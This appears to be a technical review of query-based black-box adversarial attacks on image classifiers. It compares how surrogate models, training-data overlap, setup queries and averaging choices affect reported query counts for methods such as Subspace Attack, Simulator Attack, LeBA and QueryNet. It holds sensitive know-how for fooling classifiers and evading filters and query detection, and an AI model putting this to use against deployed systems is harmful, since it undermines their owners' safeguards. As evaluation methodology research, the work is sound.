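In their main experiments, Yan and colleagues trained Subspace Attack's surrogates on images that had not been used to train the targets but belonged to the same classes. They trained the CIFAR-10 surrogates on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 images that other researchers had collected to resemble CIFAR-10. They trained the ImageNet surrogates on 75,000 images, with 45,000 from the ImageNet validation set and 30,000 from an auxiliary dataset.

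Shared images cannot explain the gap between 462 and 887 queries on Inception-v3, because the ResNets behind the lower figure had seen none of the target's training pictures. Suya and colleagues list Subspace Attack as requiring no initial data, which fits an attacker who downloads the surrogates, but in these experiments the attacker needed 75,000 labelled pictures to train them.

Yan and colleagues also varied the training set of their CIFAR-10 surrogates while attacking the same target, a wide residual network. The comparison below uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a surrogate to make its gradients more varied. Subspace Attack builds on the search procedure of Bandits, the attack without a surrogate.

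| Surrogates' training pictures | Shared with target | Mean queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | All | 111 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | None | 212 | 22 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | None | 392 | 60 | 0.3% |
| No surrogate (Bandits) | – | 713 | 266 | 1.2% |

Subspace Attack still beat Bandits when its surrogates were trained on only 2,000 pictures, none of them from the target's training set. But its mean query count was 3.5 times as high as with the target's own training set, an increase of 281 queries. Reducing the number of separate pictures from 10,000 to 2,000 accounts for 180 of those queries, so nearly two thirds of the increase arose without any change in image overlap. The larger set also contained 8,000 pictures from CIFAR-10's own test set, so it may have resembled the target's data more closely. The remaining 101 queries reflect both less data and the loss of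 shared pictures, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Yan and colleagues attribute the benefit of more pictures to surrogates that generalise better, so surrogate accuracy probably changed as well.

Dropout mattered more as the data became scarcer. Without it, surrogates trained on the target's own data brought the mean down to 59 queries, with 1.4% failures. With surrogates trained on 2,000 separate pictures, still without dropout, the mean was 519 queries and the attack failed on 9.6% of images, eight times as often as Bandits. A poorly matched surrogate can thus save queries when the attack succeeds but make it fail more often.

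The surrogates trained on 2,000 pictures also helped less in targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen class. Across three CIFAR-10 target models, they reduced Bandits' mean by 33% to 52% in untargeted attacks but by 13% to 28% in targeted ones.

### Varying the overlap but not the amount of data

Richards and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, half of a dataset's pictures and half of its classes. They then varied how many classes the surrogate and target shared, and what fraction of the pictures within those classes. On CIFAR-100, for instance, each model had 50 of the 100 classes. Five levels each of class and image overlap gave 25 combinations, and they ran each combination five times with newly trained models.

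They created adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the surrogate's gradient and keeps the perturbation within the limit. They then sent each example to the target without using any feedback. They measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy on the classes it shared with the surrogate. The table shows the correlation between success and each kind of overlap. A value of 1 would mean that success rose exactly linearly with overlap, and a negative value means that success tended to fall as overlap increased.

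| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes at low resolution) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Sharing more pictures helped fairly consistently on the two datasets with 100 classes, but not on CIFAR-10. The effect of sharing classes also changed direction between datasets. The pattern was irregular even on Mini-ImageNet, where success reached 35% with half of the classes and three quarters of the pictures shared, higher than in any neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues could not explain these results.

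Suya and colleagues cite this study as evidence that removing the overlap can seriously weaken an attack. It can, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that more shared data does not always help. The correlations also do not measure the size of the benefit. A value of 0.82 means that success rose steadily with overlap, but the rise could have been two percentage points or twenty.

Results varied more between runs when the surrogate and target shared few classes. Some of this variation is expected, since a test with two shared classes depends heavily on which two they are. But it is still a problem for an attacker with a single attempt, who could get an unlucky match even if the average result is good.

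To reduce this dependence, Richards and colleagues modified PGD to mask a random selection of the surrogate's outputs before computing each gradient. It averages over 100 such selections at every step, so the perturbation cannot rely on one neighbouring class. With masking, the number of shared classes made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and attack success rose smoothly with the proportion of shared images. The method needs no target queries, but it multiplies the local computation by about 100.

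This design separates overlap from dataset size better than the Subspace Attack experiment does. However, the surrogate and target always had the same architecture, so they still shared part of the recipe. The perturbation limit was 0.3, far above the 0.05 common on ImageNet. The attacker also received no scores, so the experiment could not include a surrogate-free score-based attack. It shows how overlap affects transfer, but not how many queries overlap would save.

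### Does the ranking change?

Feng and colleagues compared score-based attacks with and without surrogates in two CIFAR-10 tests that reduced the overlap between the surrogates' and the target's training data. In the first, they split the images of each class equally, training the surrogates on one half and the target on the other. In the second, they trained the surrogates on five classes and the target on the other five. They call both tests open-set because the attacker does not have the target's training data. By the definition used here, only the second is open-set, because the surrogates and target in the first share the same distribution and classes.

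Each attack had a budget of 10,000 queries. The table's results are averages over four target architectures, and the query counts cover only successful attacks. SignHunter, the attack without a surrogate, searches only for the signs of the gradient's values.

| Attack | Same training set | Separate pictures, same classes | Separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 97.7%, 189 queries | 99.7%, 162 queries | 99.5%, 149 queries |
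| P-RGF | 96.7%, 136 queries | 92.4%, 169 queries | 92.6%, 155 queries |
| Subspace Attack | 92.5%, 236 queries | 94.0%, 238 queries | 92.2%, 277 queries |
| TREMBA | 96.1%, 114 queries | 93.0%, 184 queries | 92.8%, 190 queries |
| CG-Attack | 100.0%, 53 queries | 99.3%, 100 queries | 98.7%, 121 queries |

When the surrogate and target shared a training set, P-RGF and TREMBA needed fewer queries than SignHunter and had only slightly lower success rates. With separate training images, SignHunter needed fewer queries on average than either. SignHunter's success rate was higher than those of P-RGF, TREMBA and Subspace Attack against every target in both tests. A researcher who tested only with shared data could reasonably have recommended P-RGF or TREMBA for saving queries, but SignHunter would have been the better choice for an attacker without that data.

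CG-Attack still led in queries, but by less. With shared data, SignHunter needed 3.6 times as many queries as CG-Attack. The ratio fell to 1.6 with separate images and 1.2 with separate classes, and in both tests SignHunter had a slightly higher average success rate. Feng and colleagues concluded that differences in images and classes do not significantly weaken the transfer in CG-Attack. That is fair for CG-Attack's success rate, which barely changed, but its mean number of queries roughly doubled.

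They expected CG-Attack to tolerate different classes because its generator models perturbations for a given picture without using class labels. Moving from separate pictures to separate classes caused a small additional loss, which is consistent with this explanation.

SignHunter uses no surrogate, but its figures also changed between tests, so the targets must have become easier for it to fool. This is perhaps because they had half as much training data. In the second test they also had only five classes to distinguish. The surrogate-based attacks faced the same altered targets and still mostly needed more queries, so the deterioration came from their surrogates. But those surrogates also had half as much training data. As in the experiments by Yan and colleagues, the surrogates had both less data and less overlap, and they were probably less accurate.

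Subspace Attack's mean query count hardly changed when the surrogate and target were trained on separate images, but its median rose from 10 or 12, depending on the target, to between 71 and 162. The surrogates no longer produced quick successes on the easier images. Subspace Attack also failed on 7.5% of images in the shared-data test, whereas Yan and colleagues reported a failure rate of 0.2% with shared data and dropout against a different target. Feng and colleagues used the original code, so the difference may come from the models or settings, but it is a reason to be cautious about this attack's low position in the table.

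The same researchers tested the attacks on Imagga's commercial image-tagging service, which recognises more than 3,000 types of everyday object. They used 20 ImageNet pictures, allowed 500 queries for each, and counted an attack as successful if it removed the three original top labels. CG-Attack, whose generator had learned from ImageNet surrogates, succeeded on 85% of the pictures. SimBA, which uses no surrogate, came second with 70%, ahead of TREMBA (65%), Subspace Attack (55%) and P-RGF (45%). CG-Attack's lead over SimBA was three pictures. Feng and colleagues describe the service's training data as separate from that of the surrogates, but they also call it unknown, so it may overlap with ImageNet.

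### When the surrogate has never seen the class

An attacker may have surrogates that do not recognise the object in the picture at all. The method of Tashiro and colleagues, output diversified sampling (ODS), can still use them. It gives each of the surrogate's outputs a random weight between −1 and 1 and uses the gradient of the weighted sum,

$$\nabla_x\left(w^{\top}f(x)\right)$$

scaled to length 1, as a search direction. This requires no correct label. The surrogate only has to indicate changes that alter what a trained network sees.

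To test this, Tashiro and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that excluded those of the attacked pictures, and used them in Boundary-ODS, a version of the label-only Boundary Attack. Such attacks work by shrinking the perturbation, so a smaller final perturbation is better. The table gives its median L2 distance after 10,000 queries on 300 pictures. HopSkipJump is also label-only but uses no surrogate.

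| Attack | Surrogates | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | None | 4.30 | 27.05 |
| HopSkipJump | None | 1.79 | 18.25 |
| Boundary-ODS | Five, trained on 100 other classes | 0.98 | 8.39 |
| Boundary-ODS | Four, trained on all of ImageNet | 0.57 | 3.76 |

Attacks without surrogates still did worse than attacks whose surrogates had not been trained on the relevant classes. With those surrogates, the perturbations were 1.7 times as large as with fully trained surrogates in the untargeted case and 2.2 times as large in the targeted case. The missing classes may account for only part of this difference, because the weaker surrogates also had less training data and all had the same architecture, while the four fully trained ones had different architectures.

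The test was also easier than its description as "out-of-distribution" suggests. The target was an ordinary ImageNet model, which had presumably learned the 100 surrogate classes along with the other 900. The attacker's training pictures were therefore related to the target's training data, though not to the attacked pictures. A target trained on a different collection might share less with such surrogates. The experiment also does not measure query savings for score-based attacks, since Boundary-ODS receives only labels.

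### Some targets do learn from public data

A closed-set test can still represent a real attack. Suya and colleagues note that a model's owner may train it on a public dataset, and that the choice of dataset may be publicly known. An attacker who knows the dataset can download it or find a model that someone has already trained on it. Richards and colleagues likewise consider it reasonable to assume that the surrogate and target have the same architecture, because many developers reuse the same basic networks. The low query counts achieved with shared data are relevant to an attacker in this position.

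Fine-tuning is a less clear case, and nearly half of the participants in the survey by Grosse and colleagues reported it. A fine-tuned target shares something with the public original, but it has learned from new pictures and often has different classes. A test in which the surrogate and target have the same 1,000 ImageNet labels doesn't cover this case. Feng and colleagues mention an earlier attack designed for targets fine-tuned from a public model and describe its success rate as very low.

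In other applications, even the label set is hard to guess. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a classifier to judge patients' pain from their faces. Someone seeking drugs might want to fool it and could collect suitable photographs, but would not know which of medicine's many ways of categorising pain the hospital had chosen. Antivirus products also differ in how they divide malware into families, and they keep revising those families. In both cases the attacker has the right kind of data but is unsure of the classes, and Richards and colleagues found transfer most erratic under these conditions.

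An attacker who can query the target may make up for some of the missing data by refitting the surrogate. Richards and colleagues point out that the target's labels carry information about the hidden training set, but each label requires a query to the target.

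## How should queries spent on training and on earlier images be counted?

An attacker who refits a surrogate to the target's answers pays for the improvement in queries. The average query number can hide this expense, because it usually covers only the queries about the picture under attack. A full account has four entries:

- Local queries go to the attacker's own models, which may have taken data and computing time to train.
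- Setup queries go to the target before the first attacked picture, for example to fit a surrogate.
- Queries on the attacked picture are what papers normally report.
- Reused queries went to the target about earlier pictures, and their answers help with the present one.

Adding local queries to target queries would make little sense, since an attacker can rent more computing time but may have no way to get more access to the target. Queries reused from earlier images are already included in those images' counts, so adding them to the current image's count would count them twice. However, an attacker who has not sent those earlier queries cannot expect the same low count on the current image.

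### Training that never touches the target

Meta Attack and Simulator Attack both involve a lot of training, none of which queries the target. In *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019) computed the gradients of several local classifiers on 10,000 images from each dataset's training set, then trained a network to predict the gradient from the image. They used three classifiers for CIFAR-10, which gives about 30,000 gradients. They do not report how long the training took.

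Meta Attack first queries the target when the attack begins. On CIFAR-10, the trained network supplies the gradient at four steps out of five. At every fifth step, Meta Attack measures the gradient along 500 pixel values, using two queries for each, and fine-tunes the network on the results. Each round of fine-tuning takes 1,000 queries, and every step takes one additional query to check whether the image fools the target. The reported mean of 1,583 queries corresponds to between one and two rounds.

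When Du and colleagues started from random weights instead of the trained network, the attack still worked on many pictures with fine-tuning alone. Training beforehand reduced queries by about 30% on average over three datasets. A network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, needed 1,765 queries on CIFAR-10, only 11% more than one trained on CIFAR-10 itself. An attacker can thus reuse local training for several targets as well as many pictures.

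One of their experiments does not fit neatly into the four entries. They trained a version of the network on gradients estimated by querying four other classifiers as black boxes, and it needed only slightly more queries on MNIST than the original (1,130 compared with 1,103). A full estimate takes two queries for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture. For 10,000 pictures and four classifiers, that would be nearly 63 million queries. If the classifiers belonged to other companies, these queries would not count against the target, but they would not be free local queries either.

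Simulator Attack replaces some of the target's answers with those of a network that imitates it, called the Simulator. In *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Ma, Chen and Yong (2020) ran the Bandits attack against 14 local CIFAR-10 classifiers and recorded every input and answer. They divided the records into 30,000 training tasks, each with 100 pairs of inputs from an attack on one classifier. In each task, the Simulator adjusts its weights to fit the answers to the first 50 pairs, then predicts the answers to the other 50. The records contain 6 million answers from the local classifiers, and training one Simulator took 72 hours on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

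Each of the first ten iterations of an attack sends two queries to the target, and the Simulator adjusts to the target's outputs. After that, only every fifth iteration queries the target, and the rest query the Simulator. An attack of 110 iterations would use 60 target queries, compared with 220 if every iteration queried the target.

Ma and colleagues also tested how much of the reduction in queries comes from training. The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 target under an L2 limit, where all four versions succeeded on every image.

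| Source of the substitute answers | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bandits) | 151 | 110 |
| Untrained network, adjusted during the attack | 105 | 52 |
| Network trained without meta-learning | 102 | 52 |
| Simulator | 92 | 52 |

An untrained network, adjusted only to the target's outputs during the attack, accounts for 46 of the 59 queries saved. The 14 classifiers and three days of training account for the other 13. Training does not change the median, so it helps mainly on difficult images. The most queries needed for any image fell from 1,470 with the untrained network to 834 with the Simulator.

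P-RGF nearly matches Simulator Attack with much less preparation. In the same L2 tests, it used one surrogate, a ResNet-110, with no training of its own, and both attacks succeeded on every image. Over four CIFAR-10 targets, P-RGF averaged 63 queries and Simulator Attack 56. On the target in the table, P-RGF needed 64. Ranking the two by target queries puts Simulator Attack slightly ahead, but leaves out its 13 additional classifiers and 72 hours.

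### Fitting a substitute to the target

Older methods query the target during training. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2017) had the target label artificial pictures, trained a substitute on those labels, and used the substitute to create adversarial examples. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) note in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* that Papernot and colleagues saved queries with a sampling scheme and that later researchers reduced the number further. They say training a substitute still takes many queries and has had limited success against complex targets.

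DaST (2020) needs no natural images. *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that adversarial examples from DaST's substitute transfer well even though the substitute classifies images poorly. The substitute can therefore be useful for an attack without being a good copy of the target. DisGUIDE, the data-free method behind the figure of at least 4 million queries on CIFAR-10, aims to extract the model.

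Once the substitute is ready, the attacker can create an adversarial example locally and send it to the target. If it works, that image counts as one query. A paper that reported only this count would make the attack seem to need almost no queries, although the attacker had already sent the target thousands or millions of inputs. The substitute also imitates only one target. Ma and colleagues point out that attacking a new target requires another round of queries and training, whereas the Simulator can be reused.

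### When does a setup cost pay for itself?

Suppose that an attack without setup needs $c_0$ target queries per picture. A second attack spends $S$ setup queries and then needs only $c_1$ per picture. For $n$ pictures the total costs are $nc_0$ and $S+nc_1$, so the amortised cost of the second attack is

$$c_1+\frac{S}{n}$$

The two attacks cost the same when $nc_0=S+nc_1$, which gives the break-even number of pictures:

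$$n^*=\frac{S}{c_0-c_1}$$

If $c_1$ is no smaller than $c_0$, the setup never reduces the total number of queries. The comparison also assumes that both attacks succeed equally often on the same images.

If an attacker spends 50,000 queries on setup to reduce the queries needed per image from 600 to 100, it saves 500 queries per image and breaks even at 100 images. Including setup, the attack averages 5,100 queries per image over 10 images, more than eight times the 600 needed without setup. Over 1,000 images, the average falls to 150. If setup takes 4 million queries and the saving per image is the same, the attacker breaks even at 8,000 images.

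A prior-guided attack cannot save more queries per picture than the simpler attack uses, so setup queries are harder to justify against an efficient baseline. Chen and colleagues report that Square Attack needed a mean of 70 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier under an L2 limit of 3. Even a perfect substitute model, with one query per picture, would save only 69 on average. Recovering 4 million setup queries would therefore take about 58,000 pictures, nearly all of the 60,000 in CIFAR-10.

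Targeted attacks take more queries per image, so a substitute can make up for its setup queries after fewer images. In one of the targeted tests by Ma and colleagues, Bandits needed a mean of 2,037 queries on CIFAR-10. At that rate, a perfect substitute would save as many queries as its setup used after about 2,000 images. Real substitutes will need more images, because some of their examples fail to transfer.

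### Learning while attacking

Some attacks have no separate setup but improve with each picture. LeBA (Learnable Black-Box Attack), from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, begins with a downloaded surrogate. It alternates between moving the picture along the surrogate's gradient and testing small changes near pixels where that gradient is large. Each test shows how a known change from $x$ to $x'$ altered the target's score for the correct class, from $p$ to $p'$. LeBA stores 24 such results and then trains the surrogate so that its own gradient $g_s$ would have predicted them:

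$$g_s^{\top}(x'-x)\approx\gamma\,(\log p'-\log p)$$

The factor $\gamma$ corrects for the difference in scale between the two models. The surrogate also learns to match the score, but matching the slopes matters more. Against Inception-v3, the version with a fixed surrogate, called SimBA++, needed 296 queries on average. Training the surrogate on scores alone reduced the mean to 277, on slopes alone to 258, and on both to 244.

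Yang and colleagues then froze the surrogate after it had learned from 1,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others, comparing it with SimBA++ using the original surrogate. The query counts exclude failed attacks, and the success rates were nearly equal.

| Target model | Original surrogate | Surrogate trained on earlier pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 183 | 151 |
| ResNet-50 | 110 | 97 |
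| VGG-16 | 99 | 96 |
| Inception-v4 | 245 | 216 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 326 | 291 |

This is a sound way to measure reuse, because the new images and the attack are the same in both columns. The benefit is modest, between 2% and 17%, and depends on the starting surrogate. With a VGG-16 instead of the ResNet-152 for attacks on Inception-v3, learning left the mean query count almost unchanged (338 compared with 337).

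The count of 151 queries for Inception-v3 is fair if the attacker wanted to attack the first 1,000 pictures anyway. An attacker who wanted only the new pictures would have to count every query from that first run as setup, which is about 302,000 queries if each failure used the full budget of 10,000. At a saving of 32 queries per picture, it would take roughly 9,500 new pictures to offset the setup.

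An attacker who wanted the first 1,000 adversarial examples anyway is in a much better position. SimBA++ would have needed about 373,000 queries to produce them, roughly 71,000 more than LeBA used while it was learning. For this attacker, improving the surrogate therefore required no extra queries.

Yang and colleagues also attacked the first 1,000 images again with the surrogate frozen, using a mean of 231 queries against Inception-v3, compared with 244 in the learning run. The lower figure cannot be used as LeBA's query count, because the surrogate had already learned from attacks on the same images and the attacker already had adversarial examples for nearly all of them.

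### A whole batch as the training set

Chen and colleagues' QueryNet attacks many images in parallel, using surrogates that start with no pretraining. In each round, the surrogates produce several candidates per image and predict which is most likely to fool the target, and QueryNet sends only that one. The surrogates then train on all the target's answers so far, and an automated search over network designs adapts their architecture.

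One of the paper's examples uses 9,500 images, so a single round gives the surrogates 9,500 answers. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, QueryNet needed a mean of 9.5 queries per image, compared with 70 for Square Attack. At 9.5 queries per image, a batch of 9,500 would provide about 90,000 answers.

QueryNet's setup entry is zero, and Chen and colleagues correctly state that it uses neither pretrained surrogates nor the target's training data. But the pictures under attack also serve as training data for the surrogates. Yan and colleagues trained useful CIFAR-10 surrogates on only 2,000 separate pictures, and a batch of 9,500 is nearly five times as large. An attacker with one picture would have to train the surrogates on a handful of query results for that picture alone, so the mean of 9.5 does not apply to this attacker.

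*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* is the source of another approach, MCG, which BlackboxBench includes in its comparison. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) describes a generator that learns, from a large set of attacks on many pictures, which perturbations are likely to work for a given picture. The attacker can use it in several ways:

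1. Draw a likely perturbation from the generator and send the result to the target, as in a transfer attack.
2. Use the target's answers to update the generator, so that it favours perturbations suited to this target.
3. Give the updated distribution of perturbations to a query-based attack as its starting point.

MCG's training counts as local queries, while the updates to its generator use queries on the attacked image. If the attacker keeps the updated generator for the next image, those queries become reused queries. Two tests of MCG could therefore differ in whether they involve reused queries.

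### Batch size, order and fresh starts

An attack that treats every image independently has the same expected number of queries per image in a batch of 10 as in a batch of 10,000, but if it learns from earlier images, its average depends on the batch size. For example, an attack might need 300 queries for its first image and two fewer for each later one, until it levels off at 100. Its mean would be 291 queries over 10 images, about 200 over 100 and about 110 over 1,000. A researcher could accurately report any of these numbers, and an attack that doesn't learn and always needs 200 queries would rank above or below it depending on the batch size.

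Order also matters when an attack processes images one at a time. Easy images at the start may require few queries, but the answers may do little to help train the surrogate for hard ones. Long attacks at the start provide more training data but use more queries. QueryNet avoids a fixed order by attacking all the images together, which makes batch size especially important.

Experimenters can prevent queries on earlier images from affecting later ones by restoring the network's original weights before each image. The published procedures for Meta Attack and Simulator Attack both take the trained network as an input for each image, which implies that the weights are reset each time. If an implementation instead kept the weights from the previous image, the attack would be reusing answers to earlier queries without any mention in the paper.

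Testing LeBA and QueryNet only with the surrogate's weights reset before each image would be unfair, since it disables the feature that distinguishes them, learning from earlier images. Such a test would still show how well they work for an attacker with a single image. For larger batches, a plot of query counts against the number of images already attacked would be more informative than one average. Repeating the attack with the images in several random orders would show how much the result depends on which images come first.

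Reusing query results can also do harm. Suya, Chi and colleagues combined a local transfer attack with a score-based attack and periodically retrained their surrogates on the labels the target returned. The table gives the mean number of queries per adversarial example found, for targeted attacks on undefended classifiers. AutoZOOM, like NES, estimates gradients from returned scores.

| Dataset and score-based attack | Fixed surrogates | Retrained surrogates |
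|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 282 | 194 |
| MNIST, NES | 1,000 | 671 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 276 | 459 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 340 | 427 |

Retraining saved about a third of the queries on MNIST but increased the number needed on CIFAR-10 by 26% to 66%. With AutoZOOM, the share of CIFAR-10 images on which the surrogates could directly fool the target fell from 66% to 20%. Suya, Chi and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect that the images in an attack are too similar to each other to make good training data.

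LeBA may have avoided this problem because it trains mainly on slopes, which carry information even when the images are nearly identical. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but they show that an attacker cannot assume more answers will produce a better surrogate.

### Choosing the easiest pictures first

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* also considers an attacker who has many images and needs adversarial examples for only some of them. Such an attacker can save queries by starting with the easy images, and the paper gives a two-phase method for doing this.

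In the transfer phase, the attacker uses the local surrogates to create a candidate for every picture, then sends each candidate to the target once. Candidates that fool more surrogates go first, with ties broken in favor of those that took fewer gradient steps. Candidates that fail become the starting points for a score-based attack in the next phase. The attacker orders these by the target's output on them, beginning with those that were closest to success.

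Suya, Chi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. Finding ten adversarial examples took 20.4 queries on average, compared with 24,054 when they attacked the images in random order and moved on from each after a success or 4,000 queries.

Most of this difference comes from trying all the transfers before starting any long attack. About a tenth of the candidates fooled the target directly, so an attacker who sends every candidate once, in random order, finds ten examples after about 101 queries instead of 24,054. Predicting which pictures are easy and sorting the candidates accordingly reduces the number of queries from 101 to 20.4.

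Sorting matters more once the easy transfers have been found. To find ten more adversarial examples, the attacker needed 1,248 queries when ordering the images by the target's earlier answers, 3,465 when ordering them by local gradient steps, and 26,336 when taking them in random order. The attacker can therefore use the answers from the transfer phase both to test the candidates and to rank those that failed.

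In a targeted attack on 100 ImageNet images, finding the first adversarial example took 28 queries instead of 15,046. Finding ten took 78,844 instead of 285,855, a proportionally smaller reduction, because only about three images transferred directly.

Attacking easier pictures first saves queries only if the attacker doesn't care which pictures succeed. Someone who needs to alter one particular photograph cannot replace it with an easier one. The order also saves nothing if the attacker works through the whole set with fixed surrogates. Attacking all 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures took about 1.66 million queries in any order. A count for "the first ten of 1,000" therefore should not appear beside an average over all 1,000.

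### Small costs that are easy to omit

One extra query per image hardly matters when an attack needs thousands, but it is more than a tenth of the total when the mean is 9.5. The count should therefore include several small or occasional uses of queries.

Some papers describe a transfer attack as requiring no queries, but an attacker has to send the image once to find out whether it worked. This test usually saves queries overall. If the transfer succeeds with probability $p$ and the attacker would otherwise run an attack that needs $c$ queries, the test saves queries on average when $pc>1$. In the ImageNet experiment with NES, where the transfer rate is 3.4% and the attack needs 18,797 queries, the test saves about 640 queries on average. For an attack that needs only 73 queries, the transfer rate has to exceed 1.4%.

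Checking for success during the attack also uses queries. The published procedure for Simulator Attack lists the two inputs for estimating a slope but no query to check whether the altered image already fools the target. One check after every iteration would add 110 queries to the 110-iteration example above, raising its total from 60 to 170. Of the 16 median counts that Ma and colleagues report for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 14 are even, which is consistent with counting only the pairs. Bandits, their baseline, also works in pairs but sends every pair to the target. The same number of uncounted checks would therefore increase Simulator Attack's query count by a larger percentage.

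Researchers usually attack only images that the target classifies correctly. An attacker has to query each unaltered image to find out whether the target classifies it correctly. If the target is right on 95% of images, this takes about 1.05 queries per correctly classified image.

Choosing the surrogates can take many more queries. Suya, Chi and colleagues measured how well all 31 combinations of their five local CIFAR-10 classifiers transferred to the target, then used the best combination for each type of target in later experiments. If each measurement took 1,000 pictures, the number they used to check their retrained surrogates, the choice would require 31,000 target queries. Divided among the 1,000 attacked pictures, this would add 31 queries per picture to the mean of 276. They acknowledge that a real attacker who tried different combinations would need extra resources.

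P-RGF's estimates of its surrogate's quality, about two queries per step on average, belong in the count for the attacked picture.

Tuning may be the largest source of uncounted queries. Du and colleagues tried several step sizes and numbers of pixel values on CIFAR-10 before choosing a combination. At 1,583 queries per picture, one trial on 1,000 pictures takes almost 1.6 million queries. Ma and colleagues examined the settings of Simulator Attack on a classifier that is also one of the four CIFAR-10 targets in their results. If such tests guide the choice of settings, their queries are setup queries, and few attackers could make that many. An experimenter can avoid them by tuning on a local classifier that stands in for the target.

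### The ledger filled in

The query counts in the table show where each method uses its queries. They don't support a ranking of the methods, because they come from different targets, perturbation limits and attack goals.

| Method | Local preparation | Setup queries | Mean queries on the attacked picture | Reused answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Attack | 3 classifiers, 10,000 pictures, training | None | 1,583 (CIFAR-10) | None |
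| Simulator Attack | 14 classifiers, 6 million local answers, 72 hours | None | 92 (CIFAR-10) | None |
| DisGUIDE | Training of the substitute | At least 4 million | At least 1, if used for a transfer attack | None after setup |
| LeBA | 1 downloaded classifier | None | 244 (ImageNet) | From all earlier pictures |
| QueryNet | None | None | 9.5 (CIFAR-10) | From the whole batch |
| MCG | Generator trained on many attacks | None | Depends on the attack it starts | Only if the attacker keeps the updated generator |
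| Hybrid Batch Attacks | 3 small classifiers | None, apart from choosing surrogates | 276 (CIFAR-10) | Optional, harmful on CIFAR-10 |

Simulator Attack and QueryNet are both listed with zero setup queries, but Simulator Attack first does extensive work on other models. QueryNet does no such preparation and instead depends on the batch size.

### When is it fair to spread the cost?

Amortising setup queries is reasonable when an attacker will attack many pictures on the same target. Someone trying to get thousands of forbidden pictures past an automatic filter would naturally put effort into building a good surrogate. Counting all the setup queries against the first picture would exaggerate how many queries this attacker needs per picture and make the filter look safer than it is. Amortising is even more reasonable if the attacker can query the target without limit, as with a model in a secure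 enclave, because setup then takes only time.

The effort of local training is even easier to spread across attacks, because the same network can be used against several targets. A defender should also assume that someone else may have already trained and published such a network, in which case the next attacker doesn't need to train one.

Other attackers care about only one picture, such as a photograph of their own face. For them $n$ is 1 and the amortised query count is the full $S+c_1$. The target may also change before the setup has saved as many queries as it used. If reaching that point takes 100 pictures and the owner retrains the target after 50, the setup has been used on only half the pictures it needed, and the attacker may have to fit the surrogate again.

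Averages also hide limits on access. Suya and colleagues list avoiding suspicion, along with caps and charges, as a reason to send few queries. Suya, Chi and colleagues cite work showing that defenders can recognise an attack from its past queries, so the risk of detection grows as queries accumulate. If the provider closes an attacker's account after 20,000 queries, the attacker cannot complete a setup that needs 50,000, however low the average number of queries per image would have been. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 16.7% of participants allowed more than 100,000 queries or set no limit, so at most that share could have been exposed to a setup of 4 million.

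The number of images is part of the threat model, like the surrogates and the detail of the target's answers. If a paper states $S$, $c_1$ and the batch size separately, readers can calculate the query count for the attacker they have in mind. If it reports only an amortised query count over 10,000 images, that figure applies only to an attacker with that many images.

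## How can averages, budgets and test images mislead?

Researchers can count every query correctly and still mislead readers when they reduce the counts to one number. An average over successful attacks leaves out the images on which an attack failed, which are usually the hardest. An attack that gives up on hard images can therefore have a lower average than one that succeeds on them after many queries.

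### Averages that reward giving up

Suppose that attacks A and B try to fool a classifier on the same 100 images, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 easier images | Solves each in 200 queries | Solves each in 150 queries |
| 20 harder images | Fails | Solves each in 1,900 queries |
| Mean over successes | 200 | 500 |
| Mean with each failure counted as 10,000 | 2,160 | 500 |

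B is better on every image, yet its mean over successes is two and a half times A's, because only B's mean includes the 20 harder images. Charging each failure the full budget corrects this. For an attack with success rate $s$, a mean of $m$ queries over its successes and a budget of $Q$, the corrected mean is

$$s\,m+(1-s)\,Q$$

Readers can apply this formula to any paper that reports all three numbers. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Feng and colleagues with a shared training set, P-RGF averaged 136 queries and SignHunter 189, but P-RGF succeeded slightly less often (96.7% compared with 97.7%). Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the means to roughly 460 for P-RGF and 415 for SignHunter, which reverses the ranking.

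The corrected mean can also mislead, because it depends heavily on the budget. At a budget of 10,000 queries, each percentage point of failures adds 100 queries to the mean, so a few failures can outweigh the queries used in all the successful attacks. If the budget were 100,000 and attack A still failed on the same images, its corrected mean would be 20,160. Papers should therefore report the success rate and budget as well.

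Papers treat failed attacks differently. Zheng and colleagues compute BlackboxBench's average and median over successful attacks only. To compare how well different target models resist attack, they divide the average by the success rate, but in the example this gives 250 for A and 500 for B, so A still looks better. *GRAPE* (2026) and *STROKE* (2026), which introduce new query-based attacks, both count each failed attack as having used the full limit. *STROKE* counts "candidate-evaluation rounds", which equal queries only if each round tests one candidate.

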